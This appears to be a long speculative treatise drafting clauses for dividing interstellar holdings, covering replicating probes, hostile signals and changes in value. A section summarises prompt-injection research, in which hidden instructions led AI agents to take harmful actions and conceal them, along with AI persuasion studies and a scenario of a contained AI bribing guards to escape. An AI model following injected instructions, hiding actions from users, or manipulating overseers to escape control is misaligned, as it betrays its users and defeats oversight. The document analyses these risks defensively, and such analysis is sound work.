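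A more serious criticism, from Sherwood and colleagues, is that the limit originally covered a whole series of missions but now applies to each one. Early planners expected 64 flights to Mars by 2000, according to the US National Academies. If each flight had a one in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, the combined risk would have been about 0.64%. If A launched one craft a year for a million years under the same rule, it could expect to contaminate its neighbours 100 times.

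Clause 5(a) avoids part of this problem by limiting each party to a total chance of one in a million per century that its activities will put an object into another holding. But there are ten million parties within 1,000 light-years of B. If each used its full allowance, B could expect ten accidental arrivals a century, which it could tolerate if they were scrap metal but not if they were self-replicating probes.

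A much smaller number wouldn't help, because nobody could check it. In 2012 a National Academies report criticised the usual method of calculating contamination, which multiplies the number of microbes on a spacecraft by their chances of surviving each stage of the mission. Most of these values could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and they aren't independent, since microbes that survive radiation on the way to Europa are also more likely to survive it on arrival. The report recommended a series of yes-or-no questions instead. COSPAR still uses probabilities, but yes-or-no questions are a better model for licensing probes, because an enforcer can establish whether a probe carries a guard and rejects faulty copies far more reliably than it can calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance.

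For microbes, American Scientist proposes a natural standard, under which people may contaminate other worlds only if they do so much less often than nature does. Meteorites, for example, carry material between planets and might carry living cells. The natural rate between stars is probably very low, so this limit would be strict, but it wouldn't hold A responsible for every spore that an asteroid impact knocks off one of its planets. Nature doesn't make self-replicating machines, so the limit for them would be zero.

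The next clause combines Forethought's departure rule, the strict liability of *Rylands*, and COSPAR's physical definition of where life can multiply. The combination and the rules on tracing and descendants are new.

> **Clause 7 (replicators).** This clause prevails over Clauses 3 and 5 where they conflict, but Clause 2(e) still governs natural drift. (a) A replicator is a machine or organism, active or dormant, that could make working copies of itself from matter and energy it finds outside its sender's holding. Craft and cargo bound for the same place are assessed together. (b) A party may build replicators in its own holding, but encroaches if it lets one leave its zone without a licence. The enforcer shall grant a licence by a set deadline if the replicator carries a verified copy of the enforcer, rejects faulty copies of itself and has consent for every holding it will enter. Craft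 that cannot replicate need only an inspection. (c) The sender encroaches as soon as a replicator enters another holding without consent, even if it stays dormant. The enforcer there may disable it at once, without first tracing it. (d) A licensed replicator may travel outside the zones. Copies it makes there count against its party's quota of common matter and need their own licences. (e) The party that released a replicator is responsible for all its descendants, however much they have changed and whatever caused the change, even if the party was careful. If the party no longer exists, the enforcers shall use its former holding to pay for repairs. Descendants that the division recognises as a party are responsible for themselves. (f) Parts (b) to (d) do not apply to microbes that escape by accident. A party's activities may carry living microbes to places in another holding where they could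 multiply only at a small fraction of the natural rate. The division shall define such places by temperature, available water and similar measurements.

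## Hostile broadcasts

A self-replicating probe needs years and raw material to take over B's system, but a radio message needs neither. The power limits in Clauses 4 to 6 would also rarely catch a message. In theory, a receiver must collect at least kT ln 2 of energy to read one bit. This is the same formula as Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, but T is now the temperature of the background noise. At 4 K, a one-gigabyte message could arrive with as little as 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules. An Earth-sized planet in B's system receives more energy than that from A's 100-watt lamp every week.

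### Jamming, exploiting and persuading

A signal can jam or blind B's instruments. It can exploit a flaw in a machine that receives it and make the machine do something its owner never authorised. It can also persuade people, as an argument, a lie or a religion does, and perhaps leave them worse off.

The enforcer can identify jamming by asking how much damage A's signal would have done if its content had been replaced with random bits at the same power and frequency. A jamming signal would have done just as much damage, while a computer virus or a sermon would have done none.

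The existing interference limits cover jamming, with one gap. Clause 6(a) lets A send B as much power as A's star would have delivered, at any wavelength. If A put all of it into a radio channel one megahertz wide, at around three gigahertz, B would receive about 10¹⁷ times as much power in that channel as a Sun-like star sends. Clause 6 forbids this only in the reserved bands, and it overrides the earlier limits everywhere else. The exemption is meant to let A use its star and get rid of the heat, so it should cover only radiation spread over a broad range of wavelengths, as starlight and waste heat are. Radio and laser signals should stay under the ordinary limits.

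### Messages that need a computer

The idea of a signal that attacks its receiver comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Carrigan (2004), in *The Ultimate Hacker*, warned that alien signals might carry harmful information, and proposed ways to test the common view that alien code could not run on our computers. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) describes a later paper in which Carrigan points out that a message can easily be too large for anyone to see its purpose. He estimates that everything a person learns up to graduate school would fit into 1 to 10 gigabytes. Sending it would take one to nine days at 100 kilobits a second, the rate he assumed for an interstellar link.

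In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech calculated that a single virus sent by strangers would have about a one in 10²⁰⁰⁸ chance of taking over a computer and spreading to others, even on assumptions that favour the senders. The senders cannot inspect the target's software, and they never learn which attempts failed. The SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005) introduces Leech as a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Leech considers an asteroid impact a far greater worry than such a virus.

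This is reassuring about strangers, but A and B have agreed on a division and may run related software, and A can learn from a failed attempt in 8.4 years. Every party will also know the enforcer's machines especially well, because nobody would accept an enforcer without inspecting its design. The enforcer can still use Leech's figure as evidence. If a signal takes over one of B's machines, somebody almost certainly designed the signal for that kind of machine, so the enforcer has little need to investigate the sender's intentions.

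The calculation also applies only to viruses, which have to fit a machine that already exists. A commenter at Centauri Dreams pointed out that a message could describe a computer and supply a program to run on it. The sender wouldn't need to know anything about the receiver's hardware, because the receiver would build the computer from the description. The commenter expects well-meaning senders to understand this problem and keep their messages simple.

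Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe. People can print a short text or a picture and study it on paper, so it can harm them only through its meaning. They need a computer to study a large message, and if the sender has compressed it, even unpacking it means running the sender's instructions.

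Hippke and Learned imagine that a government runs such a message on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The message turns out to be an AI that calls itself a friendly library. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, or offers the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. The news leaks, and some of the public campaign for the AI's release. Hippke and Learned argue that if the chance of escape is above zero in every period, the AI will eventually escape, so the only certain protection is to destroy the message.

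That last step doesn't follow, because a small yearly chance of escape adds up to certainty only if it doesn't shrink too quickly. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The guards could also end the experiment after a week. B can also use some complex messages without running them. One of Hippke and Learned's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when they wrote. Such a proof is hard to read without typesetting software that can itself run code, but B could accept proofs only in a formal language and check them with a small program of its own.

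Their argument does hold for a program that B runs without understanding and then talks to. Even so, they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read whatever arrives. The astronomer Michael Garrett takes a similar view. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) quotes him as calling the concern legitimate and suggesting quarantine, though he thinks some risk of an outside connection would probably always remain.

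### What text already does to machines and people

Text can already subvert an AI that merely reads it. In a "prompt injection", someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI working for someone else follows them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 simulated tasks. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the AI take a particular harmful action and hide this from its user. The attempts succeeded 8,648 times, at rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

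The competitors could see more of each AI's situation than real attackers usually can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. But successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so a patient sender poses a greater risk. *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark from October with its own attacks and tasks, reported an average success rate of 19.6% across attack runs.

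An enforcer that read A's written excuses would be much like an AI assistant that reads email. It would presumably be far harder to fool, but there would be many enforcers. If 100 billion of them each read one hostile message a year, and each message had a one-in-a-trillion chance of subverting its reader, A or someone like A would capture an enforcer about once every ten years.

Rule changes are an even more attractive target. Forethought suggests that if everyone votes for a new prohibition, the nightwatchmen in every system should change their policy to match. A forged update, spreading at the speed of light, could then disable enforcers across a whole region. Enforcers should accept only authenticated updates in a fixed format, and decide cases on measurements instead of arguments. The drawback is that nobody could correct such an enforcer's mistakes by reasoning with it.

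AI can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. In the first two, the AI moved attitudes 13.9 points more than a neutral chat did, on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters trailed the AI by 4.6 points in the first experiment, even though they had helped choose the topics and earned bonuses for being persuasive. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

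The AI's advantage over humans seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. When limited to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people were contacted again after a median of ten months.

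A can't hold a conversation with B, since each reply takes 8.4 years. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by one, so a one-way broadcast would have roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. To get the full effect, A would have to send a program that could talk to B's people locally. The effect of a single broadcast would also fade, though A could repeat it for a million years.

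Stone worries more about "memetic hazards", ideas so contagious and dangerous that they could topple a civilisation or persuade it to abandon its moral goals. A two-point shift in opinion on a policy is no evidence that such ideas exist, but Stone suspects that nobody, perhaps not even a superintelligence, could ever rule them out. Stone considers keeping populations from communicating at all as a defence, though separate civilisations might still arrive at the same ideas on their own.

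### Declining to listen

B's obvious defence is not to listen. B can't refuse A's waste heat, but a message harms B only if someone in B's holding receives it, decodes it, and then runs or believes it. B can stop at any of these stages without the enforcer's help.

This works less well when B has to keep watching the sky. B needs to track approaching craft and check A's emissions, and its software has to process whatever its telescopes pick up. B also has to read some messages, such as requests to enter its zone. And B may be a civilisation of billions, where one curious person with a receiver is enough to let a hostile message in. Hippke and Learned point out that nobody can contain a message that arrives repeatedly and that amateurs can pick up. SETI researchers also follow principles under which they should share their recordings, and according to Cooper, the draft of a new version doesn't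 expressly address the danger.

The division can make broadcasts easier to decline by reserving a contact band, a range of frequencies for messages between parties. Outside that band, A's signals would have to be too weak for a standard receiver in B's holding to decode, or encrypted so that they look like noise to B. B could then ignore the contact band and still use the rest of the spectrum. A would have to aim its own communications more carefully, but could still speak to anyone who wanted to listen.

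### Channel, consent, intent or content

A contact band is a channel rule because it restricts where and how A may send a message, regardless of the message's content. The division could instead require the receiver's consent, or forbid signals based on their content or the sender's intent.

| Rule | What the enforcer checks | Effect on a virus | Effect on propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Frequency, strength and format | Keeps it out of other bands | Permits it in the contact band |
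| Consent | Whether the receiver agreed | Forbids it | Forbids it unless the receiver agreed |
| Intent | What the sender wanted | Forbids it if the sender meant harm | Permits it if the sender meant well |
| Content | What the message does or argues | Forbids it | Forbids whatever the enforcer considers corrupting |

In 1936, members of the League of Nations drew up a convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace, which restricted broadcasts by their content. Each party had to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people elsewhere to act against the internal order or security of another party. It also had to stop false statements likely to harm international understanding if the broadcasters knew or should have known they were false. Germany, Italy and Japan never joined, and Britain and France withdrew in the 1980s.

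Suppose A broadcasts an argument for turning wild planets into computers, and half of B's people come to agree. A and B's leaders disagree about whether this is education or corruption. If everything A said was true, the enforcer could side with B's leaders only by deciding that wild planets are better than computers, or that B's people ought to keep their old beliefs. Clause 1 forbids it to consider either question. A ban limited to falsehoods would be little better, because the enforcer would have to rule on which religions and histories are true.

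*AI 2040* proposes to ban slavery and torture everywhere, and its supplement on space governance says that even a superintelligence may need to think hard about exactly where those bans apply. In an online discussion of the scenario, one commenter thought that a rule against brainwashing would be even harder to define. This seems right, since a person who has changed their mind may look much the same whether a good argument or skilful manipulation persuaded them. The commenter also argued that how ideas evolve over trillions of years will matter far more than the culture any colony starts with, so leaving persuasion out of the rules could be a large omission. But protecting minds from influence could also do harm. Another participant worried that believers would tell their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed forever, and an enforcer that shielded them from outside ideas would help them do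 so.

A content rule would also give the enforcer a reason to read everything anyone sends. Forethought warns that surveillance technology built to stop terrorists could also detect political dissidents, and a machine that searches messages for dangerous ideas is already very close to one that detects dissidents.

A rule against malicious broadcasts looks more neutral, but it would allow sincere fanatics and most missionaries to broadcast, because they mean well. It would also allow a broadcast that destroyed B's computers through carelessness. A's enforcer would have to search A's private plans for signs of malice, and B's enforcer would have only the message, which may be too large for it to identify a purpose.

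In 1982 the United Nations General Assembly adopted principles based on consent for direct television broadcasting by satellite, by 107 votes to 13 with 13 abstentions. Under these principles, a state that plans such a service should notify the countries that would receive it, consult any that request it, and begin only after making agreements or arrangements with them. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan were among those opposed. The main objection was that governments could withhold agreement to keep foreign views from their people, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers".

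The same objection applies to B. If B's rulers can refuse messages on everyone's behalf, they can keep the population ignorant of life elsewhere, but if any inhabitant can accept a message, one person can expose everyone else to it. An enforcer can't choose between these rules neutrally, since Clause 1 leaves B's internal affairs to B. A contact band removes the need to choose, because A may transmit and B's people decide among themselves who may own a receiver. This favours whoever already holds power in B's system, such as a tyrant who could confiscate the receivers.

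### Where the machine ends and the reader begins

The channel rule still needs a way to deal with viruses sent in the contact band. A dispute about office e-mail offers a starting point. Ken Hamidi, a former engineer at the chip maker Intel, sent six e-mails over nearly two years to as many as 35,000 Intel employees, criticising how the company treated them. He did not breach any security barriers, and he took people off his list if they asked. Intel told him to stop, tried to block the messages and then sued him for trespass to its computers.

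In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 for Hamidi. The majority held that electronic messages are a trespass only if they damage the computer or impair its working. Intel lost employees' time only because they read and reacted to the e-mails, and this did not injure the computers, just as an upsetting letter does not injure the mailbox. The dissenters thought that an owner should be able to keep unwanted messages off its equipment.

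The majority's line suits an enforcer, which can check whether B's machine was impaired without asking whether B's people were upset. It also fits Clause 3, which already allows radio waves that do no damage. But a hijacked machine may work perfectly for the hijacker, so the clause should protect the owner's control of the machine as well as its physical condition.

If B's citizens are AIs, this protection could turn into a ban on persuasion. B could declare that its citizens are not authorised to be convinced by foreigners, and every successful argument would then count as a hijacking. The division should instead protect a short list of operations that is the same for every party and includes actions such as running outside code or operating equipment, but not changing a belief. If an AI both reads arguments and runs a reactor, B can require a separate authorisation for the reactor.

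B should also have to secure its machines. A and B might use similar spacecraft, so an update that A sends to its own fleet could also take effect on any of B's ships that accepted every command they received. It would be unfair to blame A for that. The division can set a standard for rejecting unauthorised commands and protect only the machines that meet it.

A sender can lie about what a program does. If B chooses to run the program, the sender should have to list what it needs to access, such as memory or a network, and should be responsible if it goes beyond the list. B's enforcer can check whether the program stays within the list by running a copy, but usually too late to prevent the first harm, since a signal arrives without warning. A's enforcer can check a transmission's frequency, strength and format before it leaves, but should not read the message.

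Satellite television overspill and Hamidi's e-mails are the closest precedents for the next clause, though neither case had a neutral machine as judge. The 1982 principles left unavoidable overspill to the ITU's technical rules, and the clause likewise permits signals that pass through B's holding on their way to someone else if they stay within the physical limits. The clause's contact band, protected operations and rule for enforcers are new.

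> **Clause 8 (signals).** This clause prevails over Clauses 3 to 6 where they conflict.
>
> (a) *Jamming.* Clause 6(a) covers only heat and light spread over a broad range of wavelengths. All other emissions must meet the limits in Clauses 4 and 5 at every wavelength.
>
> (b) *Contact band.* The division shall reserve a band for messages between parties. Outside it, a party may not send a signal that a standard receiver in another holding could decode and read, unless the holder consents. No party has to listen to the contact band.
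>
> (c) *Control of machines.* A party encroaches if its signal causes another party's machine to run code, change its software, reveal a key or operate equipment without the owner's authorisation. This rule protects only machines that meet the division's standard for rejecting unauthorised commands.
>
> (d) *Programs.* A party that sends a program to another party shall list everything the program needs to access. The sender encroaches if the program accesses anything not on the list.
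>
> (e) *Enforcers.* An enforcer shall accept changes to its rules only as authenticated updates in a fixed format. A party that sends an enforcer a forged update encroaches on every holding the enforcer protects, even if the enforcer rejects the update.
>
> (f) *Ideas.* In applying this clause, the enforcer shall not consider whether a message is true, why the party sent it or how it affects anyone's beliefs.

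This clause doesn't protect B against persuasion. A may send lies, propaganda or, if such a thing exists, an idea that ruins every civilisation that understands it. If A persuades B's people to take their wild planets apart, A has not encroached. The clause also doesn't protect B from an AI that B agrees to run and that then persuades its guards to release it. Nor does it protect B's inhabitants from rulers who forbid them to listen.

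## Changes in what a holding is worth

Persuasion can make B's forests worthless to B even though every tree is still standing. A holding can also lose worth in other ways, and B may blame its neighbour for most of them. The table applies the three tests from the drafting of Clause 3 to four possible causes of such a loss.

| Cause | Example | Crossing test | Damage test | Value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
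| Nature | B's star ages and overheats the wild planets | No violation | No violation | No violation, since nobody acted |
| A's physical act | A burns the forests with a beam | Violation | Violation | Violation if B values the forests |
| A's competition or discovery | A plants forests of its own, so B's are no longer rare | No violation | No violation | Violation if B valued their rarity |
| A change in what B wants | B's people lose interest in forests | No violation | No violation | No violation, unless A influenced them |

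The crossing and damage tests give the same result on all four examples. Under the value test, A could also encroach by planting trees at home or by winning an argument.

Clause 3 protects only physical integrity, in line with Hoppe's view, but value can still matter when the enforcer works out a remedy. If A burns a forest, someone has to decide how much A owes, which seems to require knowing what the forest was worth and on what date.

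### Stars that burn out and galaxies that leave

Natural processes will probably change what holdings are worth far more than neighbours will. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that the energy a star gives off over its life is proportional to its mass, and that brighter stars release it faster. Suppose an even split gives A four stars of half a solar mass each and B one star of two solar masses. Both shares start with the same lifetime energy. But by a common rule of thumb for how brightness rises with mass, A's stars last about 57 billion years and B's lasts about 1.8 billion, so A has used only about 3% of its supply when B's star dies.

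B's wild planets could fail even sooner, because a Sun-like star brightens by roughly 10% every billion years. How much B loses when the star goes out depends on B's technology. If B could turn any matter into energy, it would lose very little, because a star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime.

Cosmic expansion matters for claims to other galaxies, but it doesn't separate A from B, because gravity holds the Galaxy together. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light-years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. Ships averaging 80% of light speed could reach about half of them. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the distance at 16.6 billion light-years, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*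 (2025) puts the region's boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, the same as Ord's. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond that boundary.

About three galaxies become unreachable every year, which is only one part in five billion of those now within reach. If the parties took a thousand years to draft their agreement, they would lose 0.00002% of what they meant to divide. They would lose about 20% by waiting a billion years and about 80% by waiting ten billion. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will still be reachable. Ord warns that these limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and that some evidence casts doubt on it.

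Whether this change makes a holding worth less, the same or more depends on what a party wants. Nobody who left today for a galaxy more than about 8 billion light-years away could ever return or send a message home. A party that wants to share knowledge across its whole civilisation has little use for such a galaxy, while one that wants happy inhabitants can still fill it with them. Sandberg and colleagues also mention a type of civilisation that fears invasion and would welcome the growing gaps as protection.

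Nature and a neighbour can also cause a loss together. Suppose B has a claim to a million galaxies spread evenly through the reachable region, and A unlawfully delays B's fleet by a million years. The delay puts about 200 of those galaxies out of reach. Cosmic expansion carried them away, but B would have reached them in time without A's interference, so A is responsible under the attribution test in Clause 4(c).

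### Sleeping until the sky is cold

The date of a loss could matter enormously to anyone who plans to use energy for computing. Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation wanting as much computation as possible should gather resources now, then "aestivate" (sleep through the hot season) until the universe is much colder. They offer this as one explanation of why we see no aliens.

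In their model the temperature of the cosmic microwave background falls exponentially:

T(t) = T₀e^(−Ht)

Here T₀ is today's temperature, H the expansion rate and t the time from now. The background's cooling stops mattering after about 1.4 trillion years, when the background becomes colder than the faint radiation, at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, that accelerating expansion produces. Today's background is about 10³⁰ times as hot as that, so a joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass-energy, used then, would support more computation than burning the observable universe now.

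Sandberg and colleagues accept that practical machines would fall short of this. They suggest that it might make sense to start computing at 10⁻⁸ K, after around 270 billion years, because by then quantum effects would cause more errors than heat. The colder sky would still give a gain of nearly 300 million times. Most of that gain comes at the end of the wait, so resources used early are mostly wasted.

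Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that this argument is about the wrong resource. A computer uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's disorder and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky. Today's universe is full of matter that could absorb a computer's disorder, but Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the computer must dump it into the microwave background.

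Two blocks of metal show how this works. Suppose that each has a heat capacity C of 1,000 joules per kelvin and that their temperatures are T₁ = 400 K and T₂ = 100 K. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the blocks, until both reach the same temperature, T_f = 250 K. The number of bits is

N = (C / k ln 2) · ln(T_f² / T₁T₂) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The temperature of the sky appears nowhere in the formula, so B gains nothing by waiting.

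Once both blocks are at 250 K, the only remaining temperature difference is between them and the sky. Bennett and colleagues agree that patience pays at this stage. For a body at temperature T_R under a sky at temperature T, with C now its heat capacity, the most bits it can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

If B waits until the sky is a hundred times colder, the two blocks together will erase about 106 times as many bits as they would now. A civilisation that dumps its heat too early "eats the seed corn". But Bennett and colleagues think this becomes a concern only after the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted every difference within it. Until then, it could even enclose some of the background radiation in a box and put more of its disorder there.

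Their rebuttal is convincing as an argument against sleeping now, but the date still matters to a party to the division. B is allowed to use only its own holding, so it would run out of internal differences much sooner than a civilisation that owned everything. Bennett and colleagues say that their model leaves out features of the real expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions.

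### What a thief would owe

Suppose A takes an Earth-mass planet from B and converts all of it into energy for computing. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, how much A owes B depends almost entirely on when the enforcer values the planet.

If A owes the computation that the planet would have supported on the day of the theft, A could wait 1.4 trillion years and provide it with six milligrams of matter. If A must instead provide today the computation that B would have achieved by waiting, A would need about a hundred times the mass of the observable universe. Even if Bennett and colleagues are right, B could argue about how much of the planet's negentropy B would have saved for a colder age.

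Each party would also have a reason to misstate B's plans. B would say it had meant to sleep until the sky was cold, and A would say B had been about to burn everything. The enforcer can't settle the dispute without asking what B wanted, which Clause 1 forbids.

The solution is to measure the debt in the thing that A took. If A owes an Earth-mass planet of the same composition, the debt is the same whether A delivers the planet tomorrow or in a trillion years, and B can then use the replacement whenever it likes. Measuring the debt in energy alone would miss some kinds of damage. If A opened a valve between a hot tank and a cold one in B's holding, the total energy would stay the same, but B could no longer run an engine between the tanks. The enforcer should therefore record mass, composition, temperature and structure.

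B has still lost the use of its planet in the meantime, and ordinary courts would add interest for that. Compound interest grows too fast for these periods. At 0.001% a year, a debt of one kilogram would exceed the mass of the observable universe in a little over 12 million years. Parties might want anything from no interest to a great deal, depending on how patient they are, so the division has to fix a charge in advance. Simple interest, capped at the amount of the original debt, would give A a reason to settle promptly without making the debt impossible to repay.

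### A river that shrank

If A took a planet, A can return it, but some promises concern a supply that nature is reducing for everyone. The American West has dealt with this problem for a century under the Colorado River Compact of 1922, which divided the river between an Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, Utah, Wyoming and New Mexico) and a Lower Basin (mainly California, Arizona and Nevada). The compact gave each basin the use of 7.5 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,233 cubic metres.

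The negotiators assumed that the river carried about 16.4 million acre-feet a year, based on a short record that included unusually wet years. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total promised to 16.5 million. The river has never reliably supplied that much. According to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), the river's natural flow this century has been 21% below its twentieth-century average. Over the last seven years it has been 32% below that average, at 10.3 million acre-feet a year at Lees Ferry, near where the two basins meet. These figures imply averages of about 15.1 million in the twentieth century and 12 million in this one.

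The Compact also has a causation problem much like the enforcer's. It requires the upper states not to "cause" the flow past that point to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten consecutive years. The lower states tend to read this as a promise to deliver the water. The upper states reply that they promised only not to use too much, so a shortage caused by a warming climate would not be a breach. The two readings give very different results, as the table shows. The table leaves out Mexico's share and gives amounts in millions of acre-feet a year.

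| Flow | Lower Basin, if its fixed amount comes first | Left for the Upper Basin | Each basin, with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 (assumed in 1922) | 7.5 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| 15.1 (twentieth century) | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 12.0 (this century) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 10.3 (last seven years) | 7.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

By June 2026 the Colorado River was having its worst water year on record and talks between the states were deadlocked (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). On 21 August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main reservoirs, finalised rules for the next two years. Thakore (2026), in *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*, reports that California, Arizona and Nevada must take significant cuts. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) puts Arizona's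 loss at 760,000 acre-feet a year, roughly 27% of its supply.

Nevada's fixed allocation is only 300,000 acre-feet, and the rules could cut it by up to 213,556. The state sued within days (Heath 2026, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*). The Compact has no end date, but the later agreements the states had used to manage the river expired on 1 October (Winslow 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*). Arizona joined the lawsuit that month. *Drawing a line in the sand* (Heath 2026) describes it as the state facing the deepest near-term cuts. The latest step is a federal request for more time to respond (Klepp 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). The Colorado River Research Group describes "interstate bargaining giving way to a new era of judicial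 decision-making".

A and B could not count on a court to correct the same mistake. If the division promised every party a fixed tonnage of interstellar gas and there was less gas than expected, parties that took exactly their promised amount would leave others with nothing. The enforcer could not charge them with encroachment, because they would have taken only what they were promised.

### Amounts or shares

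The upper states avoided this problem among themselves. They didn't know how much water would remain after the Lower Basin took its share, so in 1948 they divided most of their entitlement by percentage. Colorado gets 51.75%, Utah 23%, Wyoming 14% and New Mexico 11.25%. A dry year reduces each state's water in proportion, so these shares never add up to more than the water being divided.

Nobody can calculate a percentage share without knowing the total, and this drawback matters more between stars. A party entitled to a billionth of the Galaxy's gas might wait 100,000 years for the measurements. The pool being divided should therefore be local. At the stellar density used for the protective zones, about ten stars lie within ten light-years of any point, and enforcers at those stars could exchange measurements in at most 20 years. They could recalculate the shares every few thousand years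 as the stars drift.

Pooling the stars themselves would be a mistake. If A had to hand over some of its long-lived stars when B's burned out, B would have a reason to burn its stars as fast as possible, and A would be penalized for its prudence. Parties that fear bad luck can insure each other by contract. The limits on radio noise and heat should also stay fixed, so that A can follow them without news from anyone else.

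Claims to distant galaxies are harder to handle. If the parties divided a list of named galaxies, one whose claims lay near the edge of the reachable region could lose all of them while its neighbour lost none. Percentage shares of whatever remained reachable would avoid this, but would require parties to hand over settled galaxies. The parties can get most of the benefit of shares by giving everyone claims at the same mix of distances, so that each loses about the same fraction to expansion. If the cosmological model turns out to be as wrong as the 1922 estimate, the error will affect all of them.

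### Wanting more, or saying so

Even with these rules, B might prefer that the enforcer compensate it for lost value, since B values a forest more than an equal weight of carbon. But if A has to pay for whatever loss B reports, B gains by reporting the largest loss that anyone might believe.

Economists have designed schemes in which no party gains by lying about what a project is worth to it. Suppose A's project would gain A 60 units of energy and lose B 40. Each reports its figure, and the project goes ahead only if A's is larger. A party whose report changes the outcome pays into a common fund the amount the other loses as a result. If B falsely claims 70, it stops the project and avoids the loss of 40 but must pay 60, which leaves it 20 units worse off than if it had told the truth.

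This works for people who mostly want the same currency and can't easily change what they want. B might have no use for energy, or might refuse to put a value on its forests. Two parties could also collude by supporting each other's inflated claims.

A more basic problem is that B could make the claim true. If its citizens are software, B could create a trillion minds that suffer at the sight of A's star and honestly report their suffering. No test for lying would catch this, and a rule that compensated them would reward B for creating them. Under a physical rule, B's wants don't affect what A owes.

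### What the enforcer will miss

The drawback of this stability is that the enforcer will sometimes treat trivial losses as large and terrible ones as small. If A removes a dead moon that B has never looked at, it owes B a whole moon. But it would owe only a tonne of rock for vaporising a one-tonne rock that holds the only fossils of B's first living things.

The division can reduce the second problem without requiring the enforcer to judge anything. It could let each party register places and objects up to the same total mass, and have the enforcer record their structure in as much detail as its instruments allow. A would then have to restore a registered forest tree by tree. B would gain nothing by declaring everything sacred, because each thing it registers uses up part of the same allowance everyone gets.

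Some things can't be restored, such as a species that nobody recorded in enough detail. For registered things, the division could require the wrongdoer to hand over a multiple of the lost mass and energy, perhaps a thousand times. That figure would be arbitrary, and perhaps no amount of matter would console B, but the penalty would at least discourage A from burning the forest and treating the compensation as a fair exchange. The enforcer's main duty is still to stop the beam before it does damage.

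No register can protect B from losses caused by lawful competition. B might spend a million years computing the answer to a question, only for A to publish it first. If B's economy depends on selling a rare material, A could ruin B by learning to make it cheaply. These losses may be worse than any a stray radio signal could cause, and B can protect itself only by persuading A to sign a contract. But a rule against causing such losses would let every party veto what the others learn or build at home.

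The percentages in the clause below follow the river agreement of 1948. The clause's unit of debt, rule on natural losses and register are new.

> **Clause 9 (changes in worth).**
>
> (a) *Physical condition.* A fall in a holding's worth is not in itself encroachment. A party may compete, invent and publish discoveries even if this makes another's holding worthless, as long as it complies with Clauses 2 to 8.
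>
> (b) *Natural change.* Each party bears the ageing of its own stars and the loss of its galaxies to cosmic expansion. If a party's encroachment exposes another to a natural loss that the other would have avoided, the encroaching party is responsible for that loss.
>
> (c) *Shares.* The quotas of common matter in Clause 2(d) are percentages of what the enforcers measure in a local region at stated intervals. If the division assigns distant galaxies, it shall give each party claims at the same mix of distances.
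>
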